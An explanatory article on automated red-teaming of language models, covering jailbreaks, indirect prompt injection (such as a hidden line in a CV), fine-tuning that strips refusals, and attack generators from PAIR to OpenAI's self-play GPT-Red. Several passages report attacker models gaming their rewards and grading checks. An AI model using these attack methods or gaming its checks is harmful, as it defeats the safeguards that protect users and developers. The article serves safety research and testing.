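# Automated Red-Teaming of Language Models: Generated Attacks, Fine-Tuning Probes and Hidden Harms

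## What is being tested when a language model is red-teamed?

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice from American military simulations in the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the adversary, to cybersecurity, airport security and eventually artificial intelligence. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, failing usually means producing something its developer trained it to withhold, such as usable help with a weapon or an ugly generalisation about a religious group.

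Automated red-teaming uses software to search for such failures. Some programs write and refine inputs until the model gives a harmful answer. Others keep the inputs fixed and change the model, usually with some extra training, to test how it behaves once it no longer refuses.

### Where refusals come from

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by a very large number of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. The network learns its behaviour from this data, and nobody writes it by hand, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The trained network can continue almost any text, including text that no developer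 would want to publish.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of material. They show it instructions paired with good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system based on human preferences rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Safety training is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests, and its most familiar result is refusal. Refusal and similar trained behaviours are called the model's guardrails.

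Safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge rather than removing it. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) give a practical reason in *Language Model Unalignment*: a model that can explain how manufacturers make aspirin may also be able to explain how to synthesize an illegal drug, so removing the dangerous ability could damage the harmless one.

Refusal has become less clear-cut. Under the older scheme, developers trained a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this approach fails. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refused a version that asked for the same figures in more suspicious-sounding language.

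For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of training from the request to the answer. Each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r = h × s*. Detailed help with something clearly forbidden gets no reward because *s* is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, while a general answer that omits the dangerous specifics can get a high one. Testers of such a model can't only count refusals, since a reply may decline half of a request and still reveal too much in the other half.

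### The loop

In every red-teaming run, an attacker supplies something designed to cause a failure, the target model responds, a judge decides whether the response counts as harmful, and these decisions are combined into a score. In many methods, the attacker also uses the result to plan its next attempt. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary benchmark evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

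*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) ran this loop largely by hand. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to talk an AI assistant into behaving badly. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team used several models with different kinds of safety training, and the workers did not know which one they were talking to. The project collected 38,961 attacks.

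About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. Some workers, whose pay depended on how many conversations they completed, reused a template sentence and changed only the words in its two blanks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff had found that they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the dataset contains no attacks of that type.

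Ganguli and colleagues called manual red-teaming "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale, but limited variety may be a bigger problem than expense. Hiring ten times as many people would probably produce many more variations on whatever attacks occur to the most prolific of them, and a developer would have to repeat the exercise for each new model.

Automated red-teaming uses programs in place of people. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, describes the usual arrangement as an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker model writes a candidate attack, the judge grades the target's reply, and the attacker model revises the attack. This process needs no human intervention, and the attacker only needs to be able to send queries to the target. If the judge is good enough, a developer can also use its verdicts as the reward for training a better attacker model.

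Judging was hard even for people. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the Anthropic transcripts, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised it to 0.49. A program acting as judge will apply one standard more consistently than a group of people does, but somebody still has to choose the standard, and the people who disagreed about the transcripts would presumably disagree about that too.

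### The attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR. Bhardwaj and Poria define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{n_h}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of test questions and *n_h* is the number of times the judge finds the response harmful or biased.

For example, they put 700 harmful questions to ChatGPT, 500 from one collection and 200 from another, with GPT-4 as the main judge. The unmodified model gave harmful answers to 4 questions in the larger set and 15 in the smaller, an ASR of 19/700, or 2.7%. They then fine-tuned it with a method they call Unalignment, which trains a model to answer harmful requests, and asked the same questions again. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 449 questions in the larger set and 166 in the smaller, an ASR of 615/700, or about 88%.

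Even in this simple case, the pooled figure hides the difference between the model's failure rates before fine-tuning, which were 0.8% on the larger set and 7.5% on the smaller one. *n_h* is also always a count of the judge's decisions, and studies judge attacks in different ways. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that some studies decide whether an attack succeeded by checking the reply for stock apologies, while others ask a language model to decide. This is one reason two published rates may not be comparable.

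### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks through the input come in two forms that people often confuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer's content policy forbids and words the request to get around the refusal.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV and may act on it. The danger is greater when the model is an agent, a system that can take actions such as sending email or running code, because the hidden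 text can then redirect those actions.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predict what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two strictly apart. For this reason, David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Refusal training is also poorly suited to the problem, since approving a CV or forwarding a message is acceptable when the right person asks for it. The judge in an injection test therefore has to check whose instructions the system followed, while the judge in a jailbreak test can usually decide from the request and the reply.

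Writers use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently, so it helps to check what a study did before trusting its label. Many use *direct* prompt injection to mean that the user's own text overrides the application developer's instructions. In January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier edition of NIST's guide had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks".

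### Changing the input or changing the weights

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are prompt-based attacks, which change the model's input but not its weights. In what Bhardwaj and Poria call parametric red-teaming, the tester changes the weights, typically by fine-tuning, and then asks the altered model ordinary questions.

In parametric red-teaming, the parameters are the target model's own weights. A programmer might use "parametric" for a prompt template with slots to fill, like the stock sentence that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers relied on, but an attack that uses such a template is still prompt-based.

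The two approaches require different access. Anyone with an account can send prompts, but changing the weights requires what NIST calls model control. An attacker can get this through a developer's public fine-tuning service, by stealing the weights, or by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove.

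Testing such models only with prompts therefore leaves out an obvious form of attack. Developers have done so all the same. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, observe that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight, mention no tampering attacks. Researchers outside the companies have begun to test for them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine forms of tampering on 21 open-weight models and found that current training-based defences largely failed.

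Access also determines which protections a test exercises. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak its testers tried, while numerous universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The testers attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Because these results are for whole systems, they are much weaker evidence of how the bare weights would behave if someone ran them without the classifiers.

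### Three meanings of "hidden harm"

Both families of method promise to uncover hidden harms, and the phrase covers at least three different things.

One kind of failure is untriggered, meaning that the model would misbehave in response to some input that no tester has tried. For example, the crowdworkers' dataset did not include Anthropic's role-play attacks. Some untriggered failures will always remain, because nobody can test every possible input. Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They conclude that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst that the model could produce.

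When knowledge is masked, the tester may ask the right question and still not see the answer or prejudice the model contains, because its training keeps it from showing. For example, a model that declines to guess which of two people is the secretary may still carry an association between secretaries and women from its pretraining text.

Che and colleagues measured something close to this, but they studied training meant to erase knowledge rather than training to refuse. An open-weight Llama 3 model correctly answered 70% of a set of questions on hazardous biology. After one of the better erasure methods, it scored 26%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score only to 28%, so a tester who stopped there might reasonably have thought the knowledge was gone. Attacks on the model's internals, which included fine-tuning,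 recovered more, and the best of them raised the score to 66%.

That recovery raises the possibility of the third meaning, an induced tendency, which appears only after somebody has modified the model. Fine-tuning teaches behavior as well as revealing it, so if a tester trains a model on harmful answers and it then produces harmful answers, it may have learned some of them during the test. Bhardwaj and Poria therefore require invariance, meaning that a test should not add to or alter the property it measures. Prompt-based attacks meet this requirement because they don't change the weights, but a parametric test does change them and so has to be shown to meet it.

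A transcript from a fine-tuned model is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning exposed a masked harm or induced a new one. How much this matters depends on the reason for testing. A developer who wants to know what pretraining left behind, or whether safety training removed a prejudice or merely covered it, must separate the two cases to learn anything reliable. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has less use for the distinction, because anyone who downloads the model can repeat the fine-tuning and get the same harmful system. But they still need to ask how much of the harm came from the model, and how much an attacker would already need to have in order to write the training examples.

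## How do programs generate adversarial prompts?

A program that attacks a language model through its input has to search for prompts that work, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all and most produce nothing harmful. The main algorithms differ in how they choose the next prompt and how much they need to know about the target model. Many share the weakness that once they find an attack that works, they keep finding the same one.

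### One model questions another

Many later methods build on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which a DeepMind team used one language model to question another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt, and needed only query access to the target. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

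In the simplest variant, the attacker model received a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, with no examples. The team sampled half a million different questions and put them to the chatbot. The judge flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Anthropic's crowdworkers made only about twice that many attempts, including unsuccessful ones.

The other three variants used those failures to produce more:

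- **Few-shot generation** put five of the earlier questions into the attacker model's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies. The failure rate rose and the questions stayed about as varied as before.
- **Supervised learning** fine-tuned the attacker model on the questions that had worked. It drew offensive replies about as often as few-shot generation, but the questions were less varied.
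- **Reinforcement learning** trained the attacker model with the judge's score as the reward.

An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning drew offensive replies from the chatbot more than 40% of the time. But 78% of the questions it generated in that run contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to repeat one kind of question that worked.

Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and added a penalty to prevent it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it grows as the attacker model drifts from its starting point. A strong penalty kept the questions varied but made them less effective, and the 40% figure comes from the weakest penalty they tried. A developer looking for things to fix would probably learn more from the run that succeeded 3.7% of the time.

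The generated questions were also less often offensive than human ones. In a comparison set written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the reinforcement-learning attackers and 2.3% for the simplest variant. The programs were therefore better at finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive answers. These results depend on the judge, however, because the attacker model gets no reward for finding a kind of harm the judge can't recognise, and training will steer it towards other kinds.

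### Searching token by token

An attacker who has the target's weights can use much more than its replies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left a harmful request unchanged and searched for a string of tokens to append to it.

Their algorithm maximises the probability that the reply will open by agreeing to the request, because a model that begins by agreeing tends to carry on. It doesn't maximise harm directly because a harmful request has many possible answers, and nobody can predict which one the model would give. An agreeable opening is short and easy to specify.

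Tokens are discrete, so the program can't make a word slightly different and see whether that helps. But it can compute a gradient, which estimates how the objective would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. The program uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. To get a string that works widely, it sums the objective over many requests and several models.

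The method produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours in Vicuna, an open-weight model. The strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the team had never seen, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

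Gradient-guided search usually produces gibberish. A simple filter that blocks very improbable text can catch many of these strings, and developers learn little from them about what real users might type. The search also takes many queries, roughly 256,000 for each behaviour in one comparison.

### Rewriting an attack until it works

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. They wanted attacks in readable language that needed no access to the target's weights. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), runs the basic loop of attacker model, target and judge until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The attacker model's context includes all its earlier attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

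PAIR ran several of these conversations in parallel and used at most 90 queries per behaviour. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of the behaviours tested, with an average of ten queries per success, while the gradient-guided search succeeded on 56%. PAIR also succeeded on 48% of behaviours against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro. It mostly failed against the most cautious models of the time, succeeding on 4% of behaviours against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

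Each PAIR conversation is a single chain, so if it starts from a poor idea it may spend its whole budget polishing that idea. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the chain into a tree. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards the variations that look unlikely to work, before the target sees them.
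3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores its replies.
4. If none has succeeded, the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

Against GPT-4, this method succeeded on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60% with about 38. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time. Without branching, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Pruning mainly reduced the number of queries. Without it, the program needed nearly twice as many, but success stayed within 12% of the full method.

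Both methods stop at the first success. That suits a tester who wants to know whether *some* prompt will get a particular answer, but the tester learns little about how many other prompts would also get it.

### Keeping the best attack in each cell of a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) looks for a varied set of attacks from the start. It adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015 that keeps the best solution of each type instead of the best one overall. The tester first draws a grid, for example with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell can hold one attack.

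*RainbowPlus* (2025) describes the algorithm as using three language models: a target, a judge, and a "mutator" that rewrites prompts. In each round, the program picks an attack from the grid and a destination cell. The mutator rewrites the attack to fit the destination's risk category and style. The target answers, the judge compares the new attack with the one already in that cell, and the program keeps the winner. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that presents the method, explains that it moves attacks between cells because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

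The program needs only query access, and a very strong attack in one cell can't replace a weaker attack in another. But it searches only the categories that someone thought to include in the grid. The models also don't learn during the search, so the mutator gets no better at attacking, although it has better prompts to work from in later rounds.

Results vary in later tests of how diverse Rainbow Teaming's prompts are. *OpenRT* (2026), which reran many older algorithms on newer models, gave it a diversity score near zero because its prompts were almost identical from one request to the next. Another 2026 comparison, described below, found 33 distinct attacks among 1,024. The near-zero score is odd for an algorithm designed to produce variety, and it may reflect the testers' setup more than the algorithm itself.

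### Why maximising reward narrows the search

A toy example shows why the attacker model at DeepMind kept asking about invisibility. Suppose that an attacker model can write only three attacks, A, B and C, and that the judge gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the model writes them with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, its expected reward is

$$J = 0.9\,p_A + 0.6\,p_B + 0.3\,p_C.$$

Writing each attack a third of the time gives an expected reward of 0.6. Writing only A gives 0.9, and no mixture gives more. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities to raise *J*, so if it works properly, it ends up producing only A. The tester will then stop seeing B, even though B may expose a serious vulnerability.

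The problem would remain even if A and B both scored 0.9. The attack that happened to come up more often early in training would get more reinforcement, and so come up even more often. Any mixture of the two scores 0.9 on average, so nothing in the objective would favour an even split.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, also trace the problem to training, which reinforces whatever already works and doesn't reward the model for trying something new. They argue that a KL penalty is a poor fix because it keeps the attacker model close to its starting point, which doesn't help if the starting model was bad at red-teaming.

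*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points to a similar loss of variety when developers train ordinary chatbots on human preferences.

### Adding a bonus for novelty

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose is to pay the attacker model for novelty. Slightly simplified, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

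Here $\pi$ is the attacker model, *x* is the prompt it writes, and $R(y)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply *y*. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The third is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The last is the novelty bonus, which is higher when *x* is unlike the attacker's earlier prompts in wording and meaning. The constants $\beta$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each term counts.

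If every use of an attack in the toy example lowers its future reward by 0.1, an attacker that always picks the highest current reward will start with A. After three uses, A's reward has fallen to 0.6, level with B's, and the attacker begins to use both. After nine attempts in total, all three rewards are 0.3, and the attacker begins to use C as well, so it finds all three attacks.

If it keeps going, though, all three rewards will be zero after 18 attempts. From then on, an untried prompt that does nothing gets the same reward as A. A novelty bonus that is too strong therefore produces new but useless prompts, while one that is too weak doesn't fix the original collapse.

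Published results suggest that the balance is hard to strike. Hong and colleagues found that their method drew toxic replies from GPT-2 about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied prompts, and that it could also draw them from a heavily safety-trained Llama 2. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of the method found no successful attacks against Llama 2 or Google's Gemma. Researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so this result may understate how well novelty bonuses work. Still, a method that works only when tuned well is awkward to use on a new model every few months.

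An attacker model can also game the novelty bonus by making changes that raise its score without producing a meaningfully different attack. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the developers of RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning system for prompt injection, saw their attackers do this. Reinforcement learning is still popular, and *AutoPI* lists many of the strongest recent prompt-injection attackers as trained with it, including GPT-Red, which learns by self-play.

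### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change what the attacker model is aiming for. Instead of looking for the prompt with the highest reward, the model learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x').$$

In the toy example, *Z* is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. The model should therefore write A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Its average reward is 0.7 instead of 0.9, but the tester still sees all three attacks.

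With real prompts nobody can add up the rewards, because there are too many prompts. Lee and colleagues therefore train the model to estimate *Z* as it goes, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log p(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2.$$

For B in the toy example, *Z* times *p* is 1.8 × 1/3 = 0.6, which equals B's reward, so the loss is zero. If the model had collapsed onto A, the probability of B would be close to zero and its logarithm would be a large negative number, so the loss on B would be huge. That loss only helps if B comes up during training, and a collapsed model would hardly ever generate it. Lee and colleagues therefore also train on a store of earlier prompts, and they sometimes make the model's choices more random.

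Their reward has two parts:

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p(\text{harmful} \mid x, y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The first part measures how confident the judge is that the replies are harmful. The second measures how natural the prompt looks to an ordinary language model, which discourages gibberish. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how sharply each part separates good prompts from mediocre ones, and the choice matters a great deal. If the target always gives the same reply to a prompt, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the judge's score to the tenth power. In the toy example, this nearly brings the collapse back:

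| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of prompts when maximising reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share when sampling in proportion to score | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Share when sampling in proportion to score¹⁰ | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% |

Lee and colleagues encountered this sensitivity, especially with safety-trained targets, where successful prompts are rare. Only 12% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked against a small Gemma model. So they added a second stage, in which they collected all the good prompts the GFlowNet had found during training, went back to the original attacker model, and fine-tuned it to imitate them, giving every prompt equal weight. This raised the success rate to 85%.

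Ordinary reinforcement learning did better against the same model, succeeding 98% of the time. But when the team tried the attacks on ten other models, the reinforcement-learning prompts failed completely on nine. The prompts were nearly all the same, and depended on a quirk that only one of the ten models shared. The two-stage GFlowNet's attacks succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten.

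### GFlowNets in 2026

Estimating *Z* makes training unstable, and Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, found a way to do without it. Their method compares attacks in pairs. A's reward is 1.5 times B's, so the model should write A 1.5 times as often as B, and this is true whatever the total is. For two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left(\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

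They also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference is probably noise, and give no reward to prompts that contain very improbable passages. The last rule was essential because judges tend to score nonsense at about 0.2 or 0.3 instead of zero. Without any check on fluency, the attacker model kept producing nonsense and found no successful attacks.

Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each of several methods, against a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the groups:

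| Method | Attack success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The first and last methods had similar success rates, but one found three ways to make the model fail and the other found 134. The exact counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to fall into one group, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The attacker that found 134 also produced 90 distinct successful attacks on gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model it had not trained against.

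*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two-stage GFlowNet on newer models and in a second language. This smaller study, from the telecoms company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University in Istanbul, used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters as the attacker, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion as the target, and Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge. The researchers first fine-tuned the attacker on 3,100 example attacks. The share of its prompts that succeeded rose from 8% after this step to 79% after GFlowNet training and the second, imitative stage. The average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so variety increased along with success, the opposite of what happened at DeepMind.

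The Turkish attacker succeeded more often than the English one, but its prompts were less varied. When the team tried both sets of attacks on a Gemma 3 model three times the size, the English attacks kept most of their success and the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety, which is consistent with the earlier transfer results. The choice of judge during training also affected the attackers' success and variety. Training with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, instead of Qwen3Guard made the Turkish attacker more successful and less varied, and had the opposite effect on the English one.

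### Attackers that can be given a goal

Most of these attacker models learn to provoke whatever their judge detects, usually offensive or criminal content. A tester looking for something else has to train a new attacker. In April 2026 a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried to train an attacker model that accepts any goal written in ordinary language.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) started with a short description of an attack's goal. A large model expanded it into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a marking scheme for judging whether the target did what the attacker wanted. They combined these into 36,220 training instructions for the attacker model, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, giving a high reward for an attack that met the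 marking scheme, a low reward for a readable attack that failed, and the lowest for output that contained no usable attack.

The training covered 15 goals, mostly kinds of abusive or sexual content. The team held back six others, all involving code or control characters, such as getting the target to write malware or recommend software packages that don't exist. Training raised the attacker model's success rate from 34% to 85% on the training goals, and from 21% to 29% on the unseen goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the unseen goals, although it had looked weaker on the scores the team used to choose its best model.

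Some of the skill carried over to the unseen goals, but most of it didn't. The drop is hard to interpret exactly because the grading changed along with the goals. A language model with a marking scheme graded attempts at the training goals, while garak, an open-source testing tool, graded attempts at the unseen goals by checking replies for fixed patterns. For some unseen goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the large model had altered the goal while expanding it, so they were pursuing something garak's detector didn't check for.

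The training also did not make the attacks more varied. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for diversity, some runs improved both attack success and diversity, while others produced very poor attackers.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One did not train the attacker model in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They started from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics that other researchers had gathered from the internet. An earlier system had combined these at random into instructions for an attacker model. One request and two tactics per instruction give more than 8 trillion combinations, so most random attempts against a well-defended target fail.

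Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm that divides its attempts between options that have worked before and options it knows little about. Their bandit is a tiny neural network, with a few thousand weights, that learns from each verdict which kinds of combination tend to work. The program never reuses a successful combination, so the network has to look for similar ones. Over 10,000 attempts, the success rate against Llama 3 70B was 45%, compared with 9% for random combinations. Against the newer Llama 3.3 70B, it was 56%, compared with 18%. A more exploratory setting reached only 16% and 25%, so testers still have to trade success against variety, but they can now set the balance directly.

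## What changes when the attacker learns from the target's replies?

PAIR's attacker model revises its prompts but not its weights, so it carries nothing it learned from one task to the next. DeepMind trained its attacker with reinforcement learning, but against a fixed chatbot, so the attacker could keep earning rewards with one kind of question. In self-play, the attacker and target both train. Once the target resists an attack, the attacker stops getting rewards for it and has to find a different one.

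In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model built through self-play. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Its training used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models, and is the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red was trained on some jailbreaks, but it specialises in prompt injection.

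### One round of self-play

Because the target is training too, Wallace and colleagues call it the defender. A round goes as follows:

1. The program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, some files and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve. The place is usually the text that comes back when the defender uses a tool such as web search. The goal might be to make the defender send (simulated) private data to a stranger.
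3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it, until it is satisfied or runs out of time. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks look for attacks that break the rules. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts a valid attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with its job.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the job.
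7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise win by ignoring everything it reads. The validity rules stop the attacker from winning in ways that no real adversary could, for example by rewriting the search tool. GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few ordinary files.

Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective, but their attackers still found loopholes in the grading. In one case, the defender had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The team reports that attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this.

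The practice attempts in step 3 make a large difference. After each one, the attacker may see everything the defender did, often along with the probability of each token and comments from a judge. Wallace and colleagues measured the benefit with an attacker that had no self-play training. It used a fixed number of queries either for independent attempts or for a sequence in which it could learn from each reply. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

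### Why one defender was not enough

In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In principle, one defender should be enough, because each time it learns to resist an attack, the attacker should move on to another until it has found every weakness. Adding more defenders fixed the problem, especially when they were robust to different attacks.

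Suppose that attack A works on the first defender 90% of the time and never works on the second, while attack B does the opposite. An attacker that only meets the first defender can submit A every time and win 90% of its rounds. If it meets both equally often, submitting A every time wins only 45%. To win 90% again, it has to try both attacks in practice attempts and submit whichever one works, so training now rewards it for investigating its opponent. This incentive depends on the defenders having different weaknesses. If some attack C beat both of them 95% of the time, the attacker could simply submit C every round.

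Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with frozen weights, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, and the team concludes that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

The reinforcement-learning attacker that Lee and colleagues tested had found only one model's quirk, so its attacks' failure to transfer was a bad sign. OpenAI interprets failure to transfer more favourably, which is reasonable because its attacker found attacks for all nine defenders. But the test only shows that attacks vary between defenders, since an attacker with exactly one trick for each would produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues read the attacks against a single defender and found them diverse, which is weaker evidence of variety than a count of distinct attacks like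 the one in *Stable-GFlowNet*.

Better evidence suggests that training the attacker and defender together helps. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not forgetting old skills as it learned new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender improved mainly against that defender, did worse against others and was more likely to get stuck on one strategy. Defenders also ended up more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one.

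### GPT-Red against human attackers

The main comparison uses scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario, had GPT-Red write a new one and ran it against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time and the human attackers 13%, according to ThreatCluster's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026).

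Part of that gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try drafts on the defender first. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from testing. GPT-Red could test its drafts too, so the difference between 84% and 13% reflects both testing and training. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 using the same tool is more informative about training, and GPT-Red still did better. It succeeded more often for a given number of queries, and it also tended to make more of them.

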